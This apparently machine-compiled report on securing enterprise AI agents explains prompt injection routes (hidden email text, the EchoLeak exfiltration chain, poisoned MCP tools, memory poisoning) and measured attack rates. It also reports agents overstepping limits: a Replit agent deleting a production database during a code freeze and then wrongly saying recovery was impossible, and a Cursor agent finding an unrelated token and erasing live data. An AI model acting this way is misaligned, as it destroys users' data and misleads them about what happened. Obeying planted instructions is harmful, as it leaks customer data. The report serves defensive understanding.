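# Securing AI agents in companies: how they can be attacked, how they are constrained, and why staff bypass slow controls

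## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, so it can change things as well as write text. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or running a command. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to check and send, while an agent with access to the mail and payment systems can send the letter and pay the refund itself. An enterprise agent does this kind of work on a company's own systems and data.

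Some of the systems agents can now reach are sensitive. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 Cisco report, describes assistants connected to ticketing systems, code repositories, chat platforms and cloud dashboards. Some can query internal databases or propose code changes with little human involvement. In Cisco's report, 29 percent of organizations said they were ready to secure such deployments. Cisco sells security products and benefits from a low figure, so the number deserves some caution.

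### How widely companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from May 4 to June 8. Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

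The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. This is close to the definition above, but respondents had to judge for themselves what counts as acting, and it groups an agent that files meeting notes with one that pays invoices. The 40 percent figure also relies on people describing their own employers, and it includes companies that have scaled agents in a single department. Only about two in ten of all respondents reported scaling agents across the whole organization, compared with 47 percent for chatbots. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the trend, though the flat figure for smaller firms does little to promote its services.

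A second consultancy's survey gives a lower figure for a more demanding test. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), Deloitte questioned 501 senior US business leaders between April and June. It found that 15 percent had scaled deployments in which several agents work together, 43 percent were expanding their use and 42 percent were still testing small numbers of agents. These shares add up to 100, which suggests that Deloitte surveyed only companies already using agents. If so, the survey cannot show what share of all companies use them. Of those surveyed, 26 percent thought their risk, security and governance arrangements were ready for agents.

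### The loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The paper is about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and similar agents. But the cycle it describes is common to agents in general, and a customer-support agent makes it easy to follow.

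A customer emails to ask where a parcel is. The message starts the runtime, which is the program around the model. The runtime combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any relevant notes from earlier sessions and the customer's message into one text, and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured request to look up the orders for the customer's email address. The runtime parses the request, runs the query, adds the result to the text and passes it all back. The model then returns a request to send an email, with the reply already written, and the runtime sends it. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

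The model only produces text, and the runtime acts on that text, so the model never touches the database. The runtime can refuse a request, whereas a line in the standing instructions such as "never disclose customer data" only makes some outputs less likely, and later text can override it. Pirch and colleagues therefore compare the runtime to the kernel of an operating system (the core program that decides which software may use which files and devices) and treat the model as an untrusted user whose every request needs checking.

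Another problem with the loop is that it puts the company's instructions and the stranger's email in the same text. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular OpenClaw-type agents, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted material this way.

Conventional software can also connect mailboxes to databases, but a programmer fixes the order of its steps in advance, while an agent's steps depend on how the model interprets each new text. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from IBM, Google, Cisco and others, makes this distinction in a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) places a rule-based ticket router at level 2 and an agent that processes invoices, planning several steps within one domain, at level 3. The coalition wants companies to apply its stricter controls from level 3 upward.

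Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. The team that runs the customer database can put an MCP server in front of it, and any agent that supports the protocol can then list the server's tools and call them without its own custom connector. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, describes MCP as the most widely adopted protocol of its kind. MCP originally had no authentication, but its developers added it later. The protocol covers the link between the agent and the MCP server, but it does not yet fully settle how that server logs in to the system behind it, so companies often write custom code for that step.

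### What a support agent can read, change and send

Suppose that the support agent belongs to a retailer and answers customers' emails around the clock, with nobody at a keyboard. A plausible set of permissions looks like this:

| | The support agent's reach |
|---|---|
| Read | Every message and attachment in the support mailbox, whoever sent it; any customer's record, with name, address, orders and past complaints; the internal help articles |
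| Change | The status of a ticket; the notes and contact details in a customer's record |
| Send | Email from the company's address, with any content, to any recipient |

Two of the agent's permissions are broader than a typical email requires, although a human support clerk has much the same access and it is not usually considered excessive. The database tool can return any customer's record because the company cannot know in advance who will write in. The mail tool can send to any address because customers use many different mail providers.

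In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade agents on seven dimensions of flexibility. They also distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The support agent is at or near the flexible end of three dimensions: it takes in text from arbitrary outsiders, handles sensitive data, and can execute as well as retrieve. A simple chatbot is at the opposite end of all three. Kim and colleagues argue that more flexibility generally means less security, because each added freedom gives an attacker another place to start. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly puts the processing of personal data by a highly capable agent in its highest risk class, along with financial operations.

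### Whose name is on the action

When something goes wrong, the company will want to know who did it, and the answer depends on how the agent got its access.

The crudest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login, whether a password, a personal key or a browser window where the employee has already signed in. The agent can then do everything the employee can, including things unrelated to its task. South reports that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the employee's own, so an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them changed a record. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an operations agent that reuses an engineer's credentials to change production settings and leaves only ambiguous log entries. To cut off such an agent, the company has to reset the employee's access.

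Another method is an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the password. OAuth is the standard behind the screen where an app asks to see someone's calendar. The employee signs in with the calendar's provider and approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues a token that the app sends with each request. A token can carry fewer rights than the employee has, it can expire after minutes, and the company can revoke it without affecting the employee's account.

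The information a provider writes into an agent's token determines whether the token leaves a usable trail. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, a token for work on a user's behalf names the user as its subject and the agent as its actor, and a log that records both can show who delegated the work and what carried it out. If the token names only the user, the trail is no better than if the agent had borrowed the user's login. South calls this impersonation and argues that companies should replace it with delegation in which the agent stays visible.

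Alternatively, the agent can have its own account, with rights that an administrator grants to it directly. Microsoft advises companies to use a dedicated agent identity for this, rather than an ordinary user account or the kind of account that conventional software uses. This identity requires a human sponsor and has a distinct audit log, which shows that the agent acted. It is harder to establish who wanted the action, and sometimes nobody did. The sponsor is responsible for the agent in general but may never have seen the email that prompted a particular reply.

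Agents with their own accounts usually present tokens too, but the tokens differ in whose name they carry as the subject, which determines what the agent can reach. Microsoft's example is a support agent that reads the tickets a signed-in employee is allowed to see, so a junior clerk's agent can open only what the clerk can. The retailer's agent works at night with no employee signed in, so it needs its own account, and it can open whatever the administrator has granted, no matter who writes to it. Agents that serve a whole team raise another problem because team members may have different permissions, and South found no widely used protocol that handles this.

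Official guidance is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how a company can bind an agent's actions to a human's authorization in a way that nobody can later deny. NIST has since released a summary of the replies, but the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as soliciting comments.

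### Two ways to fail, and the price of prevention

An attacker can turn the agent against the company, usually by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anyone who can email the retailer can try this on its support agent. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a case in which an invoice agent has broad write access to the financial systems, and an attacker uses prompt injection to make it alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments.

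An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In another of the coalition's scenarios, a support agent combines its customer database, help articles and email in a way that nobody foresaw, gathers sensitive records and sends them outside the company. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but in each the agent uses only the permissions the company gave it, so a system that checks only permissions would allow every step.

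Least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, reduces the damage in either case. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, and Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set it when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can access. Pirch and colleagues describe projects that run an existing agent in a sandbox because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone. A company can also require an approval prompt, which means a human must allow a given action before the agent carries it out.

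Each of these controls takes up somebody's time. An administrator has to work out what access the support agent needs, and do so again whenever its job changes. A developer whose agent needs a website that the sandbox blocks must request an exception and wait. Users have to answer approval prompts, and South expects them to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving by reflex. Some employees may turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools used for work without the employer's approval or knowledge, where none of the company's controls apply. If a clerk must read each of the support agent's replies before it goes out, a customer who writes at midnight waits until morning. The clerk also spends part of the day checking order numbers against the database, which is the work the retailer bought the agent to do.

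## How do attackers take over an agent through the material it reads?

The retailer's support agent has to read email from strangers, and each email is added to the same text as the company's standing instructions. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection without a password, just by emailing the public support address. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the planted text reaches the agent through an email, document or web page, and direct when a user types it into the agent's own input.

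### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Websites have had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website builds those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL where the form asks for a name, the database may run it, and the attacker can then read or change everything stored there. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never treats that text as a command.

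*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, sets out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 argument that prompt injection probably has no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection, though developers who know that fix may assume it does. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model may act on that line as though the recruiter had written it.

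Developers can make this less likely by putting labels around the CV to mark it as data, or by training the model to put the developer's instructions above anything in a document. David C thinks such measures are worth using, but they reduce successful attacks without ruling them out, because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He is more wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in many other ways.

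David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he argues that they cannot fully fix a language model, so a company should assume that an attacker may at some point control the agent's tools, and should limit what those tools can do. If the company cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may be a poor use for a language model.

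This argument doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. Models differ widely in how often planted text works on them, which suggests that training has some effect. But unlike a parameterised query, training does not guarantee that an attack will fail. David C also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because companies had by then built databases into most websites and few had protected them. He expects the same with generative AI if companies add it to most of their software before they think about injection.

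### An attack on the support agent

Suppose an attacker emails the retailer about a late parcel. The email asks an ordinary question, followed by a passage worded like an internal company procedure, in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. The runtime passes the whole message to the model, including the hidden passage.

The model first looks up the attacker's own order, as it would for anyone. It then follows the planted passage and calls the database tool to retrieve other customers' records. The runtime allows the request because the agent must be able to open any customer's record. The results are added to the text the model reads, and the model calls the mail tool to send them in a reply. The reply goes to the person who wrote in, so the address looks normal, and the log shows some lookups and an answered email.

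The attack works because the agent reads text from outsiders, can open data worth stealing and can send that data out. Its job requires all three, and designs that limit the damage a deceived agent can do generally remove one of them.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes these attacks to most agents' failure to enforce a ranking of instructions. The developer's instructions should have the highest priority, followed by those of the company running the agent, then the user's, then anything from outside. But the runtime adds tool results to the model's text without marking their rank, so an email can have as much influence as the company's instructions. Chu reviewed the research on attacks through tools and concluded that every documented case results from this failure. That is one author's reading, though it fits the NCSC's account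 of the model.

Commercial products have failed in the same way. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents in 2025. One agent helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone able to open a bug report could send text to the agent, which started work when the project's owner tagged the report.

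The team hid instructions in the underlying text of a bug report, where the agent read them but the web page did not show them. When the report described errors that did not match the code, the agent often treated the report as correct. Planted text could therefore influence the agent's proposed fix. It could also lead the agent to misuse its command-line tool, which let the team run their own programs on the machine hosting the agent. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects.

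Eykholt and colleagues worked in an isolated copy of the system and had access to its code, which they say saved time but was not necessary. An outsider could have practised on their own project, because the agent posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed. The agent ran on open-source models that its developers hosted themselves, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest current models. The developers had treated the tag as the owner's consent to anything the agent then did, but the owner could not see the hidden instructions.

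### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented enterprise case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organization's files and messages. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account and ends by recommending the protection Aim sold against this type of attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from published material, and most of its technical detail also comes from Aim.

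The attacker could take anything in the text that Copilot was working from. According to Ravia, this included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint, Office files and Teams chats. A single attack therefore exposed only one employee's conversation and the material Copilot had retrieved for it, all of which that employee could already open. However, an attacker could write to many employees.

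The researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email took effect only when the employee, using Copilot normally, asked a question and Copilot's search returned the email as relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace subjects, assuming that the search would split it up and match each piece separately.

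The attack had to get past several protections that Microsoft had given Copilot. One was a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

The researchers then needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email, but its answer could include a link to the attacker's server with a secret in the web address, which would be delivered when the employee clicked. Copilot removed outside links from its answers for this reason, but it missed links written in a less common format. The researchers next replaced the link with an image, which a browser fetches without a click. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request,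 so the data left through Microsoft's own systems. An instruction in the email also stopped Copilot from listing the email as a source.

Taking away an agent's mail tool therefore does not block every way of sending data out, because the software that displays its answers may also contact outside servers. The retailer's agent already has permission to email anyone, so an attacker needs only the first step, which makes stealing data from it easier than it was from Copilot.

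Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack during those four months. On June 11, Microsoft published an advisory under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim released its research. Aim told SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's changes also reportedly included options to sometimes keep Copilot from using outside messages, though Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot may then ignore information an employee needs.

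Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, and Aim knew of no customer who had suffered harm. Microsoft is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in saying so, and the published accounts cite no independent check. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which goes a little far for a demonstration by researchers who reported it privately. EchoLeak is good evidence that several ordinary defences can fail together in a widely used product, but it does not show how often criminals attempt anything similar.

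### Poisoned tools, packages, memory and messages

Attackers can plant instructions in tool descriptions as well as in emails and documents. An agent that uses MCP loads a description of each tool into its context when it connects to a server, and whoever controls the server can put instructions in those descriptions. The hostile text is then in the agent's context before the user types anything, and the user may never see it. Chu cites a preprint that analysed hundreds of open-source MCP servers and found such instructions in 5 percent of them, but advises treating the figure as preliminary because the work had not been peer reviewed. A separate study that Chu cites found 47 malicious servers in public registries. These servers stole credentials, ran the attacker's code or secretly altered results.

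In one documented case, a compromised server that connected agents to Postmark, an email service, added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every email the agents sent through it. Chu classes this as tool poisoning. As described, though, the server itself changed the emails, so the attack would work even if the model never followed a planted instruction. If the retailer's mail tool came from such a server, the agent could answer every customer correctly while the attacker read all the replies.

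Attackers can also get in through ordinary software packages, since agents depend on dozens of them. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account, publish a harmful update or register a package whose name differs from a popular one by a letter. Some agents also automatically install add-ons, often called skills, from shared registries, so one malicious entry can reach every agent that installs it. A scan for altered files would miss plain-English instructions that were there from the start. Attackers have already published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw.

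Memory lets an attack take effect weeks later. Chu illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent that keeps notes between sessions. A customer attaches a receipt whose tiny print contains an instruction about how to treat that customer's future refunds. The agent saves the instruction with its summary of the case and sends a normal reply. Six weeks later it retrieves the note as background to a new request and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The ticket and the refund both look routine in the logs, so an investigator would have to connect them. The retailer's agent could also store such an instruction, because it can edit the notes in customers' records, and it may read them again the next time the customer writes.

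Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker needs to poison an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by an insider who can already reach the agent's components, and consider it severe but less practical. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers got planted entries into memory 98.2 percent of the time by sending the agent ordinary queries. That figure counts stored entries, which would cause harm only if the agent retrieved them and acted on them. Even so, the experiment suggests that anyone who can talk to an agent that writes its own notes may be able to add entries to its memory.

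A shared document library has a similar weakness. In another experiment in Chu's survey, planting five documents in a collection of more than 10,000 was enough to give attackers the answers they wanted over 90 percent of the time. The library's search ranks documents by how closely they match the question, without considering whether they are trustworthy, and an attacker can write a very close match.

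Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which pass each other requests and summaries. In the refund example, the support agent might hand the case to a billing agent and include the planted instruction in its summary. Digital signatures would not help, since they would correctly show that the support agent had sent the message. Chu describes an experiment in which one doctored image, given to a single agent, spread through repeated messages to more than a million others. This kind of spread depends on agents relaying material to each other freely. Two agents that exchanged only an order number and an amount would be much harder to attack this way.

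Some attacks need no instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route, with examples such as a harmful software package or a false value in a financial transaction. If an invoice carries the attacker's bank account number, an agent can pay the attacker while doing what the company asked. Better separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the account number is data.

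### Which routes researchers have studied

Chu sorted 116 research papers, published between 2021 and April 2026, by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to have an effect. Some papers counted more than once, so there are 144 entries. The table covers the parts of an agent that receive outside material.

| Way in | Entries | Of these, attacks that act in a later session |
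|---|---|---|
| Results that tools return, such as emails and web pages | 27 | 3 |
| Stored memory and document libraries | 25 | 6 |
| MCP servers, packages and add-ons | 12 | 1 |
| Messages between agents | 15 | 3 |

The largest group, with 32 entries, covers attacks on the underlying model, and the remaining 33 cover governance and the model's reasoning. Tool results and memory are therefore fairly well covered, while servers, packages and messages between agents have each received about half as much attention. Delayed attacks are the larger gap. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks that Chu reviewed tests an attack that starts in one session and takes effect in another, so a vendor that claims to stop the refund attack has no standard test to show it.

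These counts are rough. The survey is a preprint, Chu did all the sorting alone, and the number of defence papers is given as 18 in one place and 15 in another. It also mostly leaves out vendors' advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where work on malicious packages often appears first. Still, the gap remained even though Chu included 26 recent papers specifically because they dealt with neglected areas. The survey also claims that the neglected attacks are the most severe, but counting papers cannot establish that.

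### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates vary widely and depend heavily on the model and the strength of the attacks. Chu cites a study of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which 50 to 80 percent of attacks worked. Images can also carry attacks. Chu describes another study in which researchers altered less than 5 percent of the pixels on web pages. The changes, which a person would not notice, succeeded 67 percent of the time in misleading agents that view pages as pictures. Giving those agents more steps to reason sometimes made them easier to mislead. Many of the models in these studies are now old.

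A much newer test produced far lower figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation from a firm called Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios it had withheld from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or the phishing of credentials.

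| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action | None of 720 attempts |
| Recent Claude models in bypass mode, with no additional safeguards | 0.09 percent on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review | 5.83 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03 percent |

The Claude result is weaker evidence about the classifier than it first appears, because the Claude models in bypass mode already resisted all but about one attack in 1,100, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. Automatic review made a larger measurable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it, though about one attack in 17 still worked.

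Anthropic sells one of the two products and chose to publish the comparison. The attackers had also optimised their text against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic argues that this was fair because every model in the test faced attacks that were new to it. The effect on the comparison is hard to judge. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a competitor's model, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to fix the old one's weaknesses.

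Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published. The test covers coding agents that use a browser, and its rates may not apply to an agent that reads a support mailbox.

If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. But the ten runs of each scenario repeated the same attack, so the sample is closer to 72 independent trials, and zero successes in 72 trials would be consistent with a rate of up to about 4 percent.

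A real attacker could also revise the text after each failure, whereas the Trajectory Labs attacks were fixed in advance. Attackers who adapt have beaten many published filters. Chu notes that most evaluations still use a fixed attack, and that they seldom report how much legitimate work a filter blocks. A filter that stops 95 percent of attacks but also stops 40 percent of normal actions would be of little use to a company.

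Public competitions come closer to what a determined attacker would do, because participants keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from 2025. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer across 41 scenarios. Every model failed at times, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers, so an attacker could sometimes reuse an existing strategy.

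The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. The security firm Gray Swan runs them with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several large developers. Their involvement makes the competition more independent than a test commissioned by one company, although the developers have a stake in the results. Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest, partly funded by Reflection, with cash prizes for attacks on agent products as companies sell them.

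The rates in the competition count every attempt, including clumsy and exploratory ones, so they do not measure a persistent attacker's chance of eventually getting through. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker could expect one success in about 200 tries if the tries were independent. The retailer's support address accepts email from anyone, and sending 200 messages costs next to nothing.

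## What harm can an agent do with access it was properly given?

An agent can do serious damage without anyone planting text for it to read. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, systems accepted harmful requests because they were made with valid access.

An agent can cause harm through error, overreach or attack, and each has different remedies. An error happens when the agent attempts its task and gets something wrong, such as refunding the wrong order. Overreach happens when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. In an attack, an outsider steers the agent or uses its access directly.

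### Permissions that people hold but rarely use

Companies tend to grant employees broad access so that they don't have to stop work to ask for a missing permission, and few companies revoke that access later. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and Cyera, which sells data security, examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers for Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). The workers used 4 percent of the permissions over 90 days.

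The study counts each kind of action on one kind of record as one permission. Oso gives the example of a sales manager with eight permissions who, in 90 days, views 15 sales opportunities and edits three of them. She has used two of her eight permissions, viewing and editing, no matter how many opportunities she could have opened. On a separate measure, workers touched 9 percent of the sensitive data they could reach.

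Much of the 96 percent of permissions that go unused probably belongs to people who never open the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. Multiplying those two figures would put total use below 1 percent, not 4 percent, so either a few busy applications must be raising the average or the two firms are counting different things. A 90-day window also misses permissions that people need once a year, such as an accountant's rights at year end.

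Oso reports that 31 percent of workers can change or delete sensitive data and that 13 percent can reach regulated data, such as health or financial records. Cyera's summary applies the 31 percent to regulated data, which cannot be right if only 13 percent can reach it, so Oso's wording is safer to use. Both firms profit from concern about permissions, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, writes in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he suspected excess access before seeing the results. It is believable that workers have more access than they need, but the exact percentages need independent confirmation.

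Neray argues that excess access used to be tolerable because people work slowly, use judgment and fear losing their jobs, and that none of this restrains an agent. But the study measured only people, and Oso labels its claim about what an agent would do with the same access as illustrative. The danger arises mostly when a step fails and the agent looks for another way to finish, because it may then use any permission it has. It does not normally try each permission in turn. Many agents work with borrowed access. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 31 percent of organizations let agents operate under human users' identities, and 43 percent relied on service accounts that several programs share.

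### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. On July 18, 2025, he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, the live one that the application depends on. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, a weaker source than Lemkin or Replit, reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

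The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. LatestLY reproduces a post, also from July 18, in which Lemkin says this was wrong and the rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) had worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. He got the data back in both accounts, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

The deletion was overreach, since Lemkin had asked for no changes, and the false statement about the rollback was an error. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable and something that "should never be possible". Fortune reported that Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on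 a mode in which the agent only plans. Of these changes, separating the databases would have prevented the loss without requiring more of the user, because the agent could have destroyed only a test copy.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool, with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. According to Crane, it then took nine seconds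 to delete the production volume and the backups stored in it, with one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

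Railway's statement on the case, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway recovered all the customer's data and that the customer is running again. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data center fire, and the agent's request did not affect them. So the agent deleted only the backups that a customer could see and use.

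Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace or a single project, but that the token-creation screen did not make this choice obvious. Crane's complaint was partly about what a token can do, and the limits Abdelwahab describes only restrict where it works, so even a token limited to the right project might have allowed the deletion. A token that could only change domains would have prevented it, as would a sandbox that kept the agent out of unrelated files.

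Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, while its API, the interface through which programs send requests, carried it out immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API too. The delay would not have stopped the agent, but Crane could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon. It takes almost none of a user's time. Crane also wants a confirmation that no agent can complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. That would be a stronger barrier, but companies' automated scripts rely on the API to act without a person present.

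When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's output included a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, an error made the agent's overreach worse. But a model writes such explanations after the event, in answer to a question that already implies fault, so they are poor evidence of what caused the action. The same is true of the Replit agent's statement, reported by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The sequence of requests is better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on it. Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop it, just as Lemkin's freeze did not stop the Replit agent.

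### Steps that are each allowed

Ordinary access control checks whether an account may perform an action on a resource. At PocketOS, every step passed this check. The agent could read the file because it ran on the user's machine. The token was genuine and allowed its holder to delete volumes. No check covered the whole sequence, in which an agent working on a test system used a domain token to erase live data.

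Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing systems mostly decide each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, but doing both in one session can leak the file's contents. To catch this, a control has to record what the agent has already read and take it into account when deciding what the agent may do next.

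The retailer's support agent shows why such a rule is hard to write. The agent normally looks up a customer and then sends an email, so a rule against sending email after reading customer data would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job. The retailer would need a narrower rule, such as allowing the agent to send a customer's details only to the address on that customer's record. Someone has to devise that rule, test it and handle cases where a customer has just changed addresses.

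Delegation between agents adds a second gap. Suppose the support agent may propose refunds but not pay them, and it passes a case to a billing agent that may pay anyone. A conventional check on the payment covers only the billing agent's rights, which are sufficient. Tallam proposes that the check cover the whole chain and allow only what every member may do, so the support agent could not obtain a payment by asking a more powerful agent. A person with the right to approve refunds would have to start the chain.

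Tallam, who gives a company address, built the core of such a system and reports that each decision takes a few millionths of a second, so the check itself would not hold up an agent. But Tallam argues for the design's security properties without formally proving them and has not tested the design on a live agent benchmark. The speed figure also excludes the drawbacks that matter most to a company, which are the work of writing the rules and the legitimate tasks they block.

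Anthropic briefly describes three actions that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped inside the company, none of which involved an attacker. The descriptions are enough to suggest a fixed limit that might have worked as well.

| Situation | What Claude tried | A fixed limit that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive had failed | Publish the same report on a public code-sharing site | A network rule that lets the agent reach only company storage |
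| A long-running session | Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | An account that can stop only its own user's jobs |
| A user had asked for read-only access to billing data | Assign a cloud role with full administrative control | A cap on the roles that the agent can grant |

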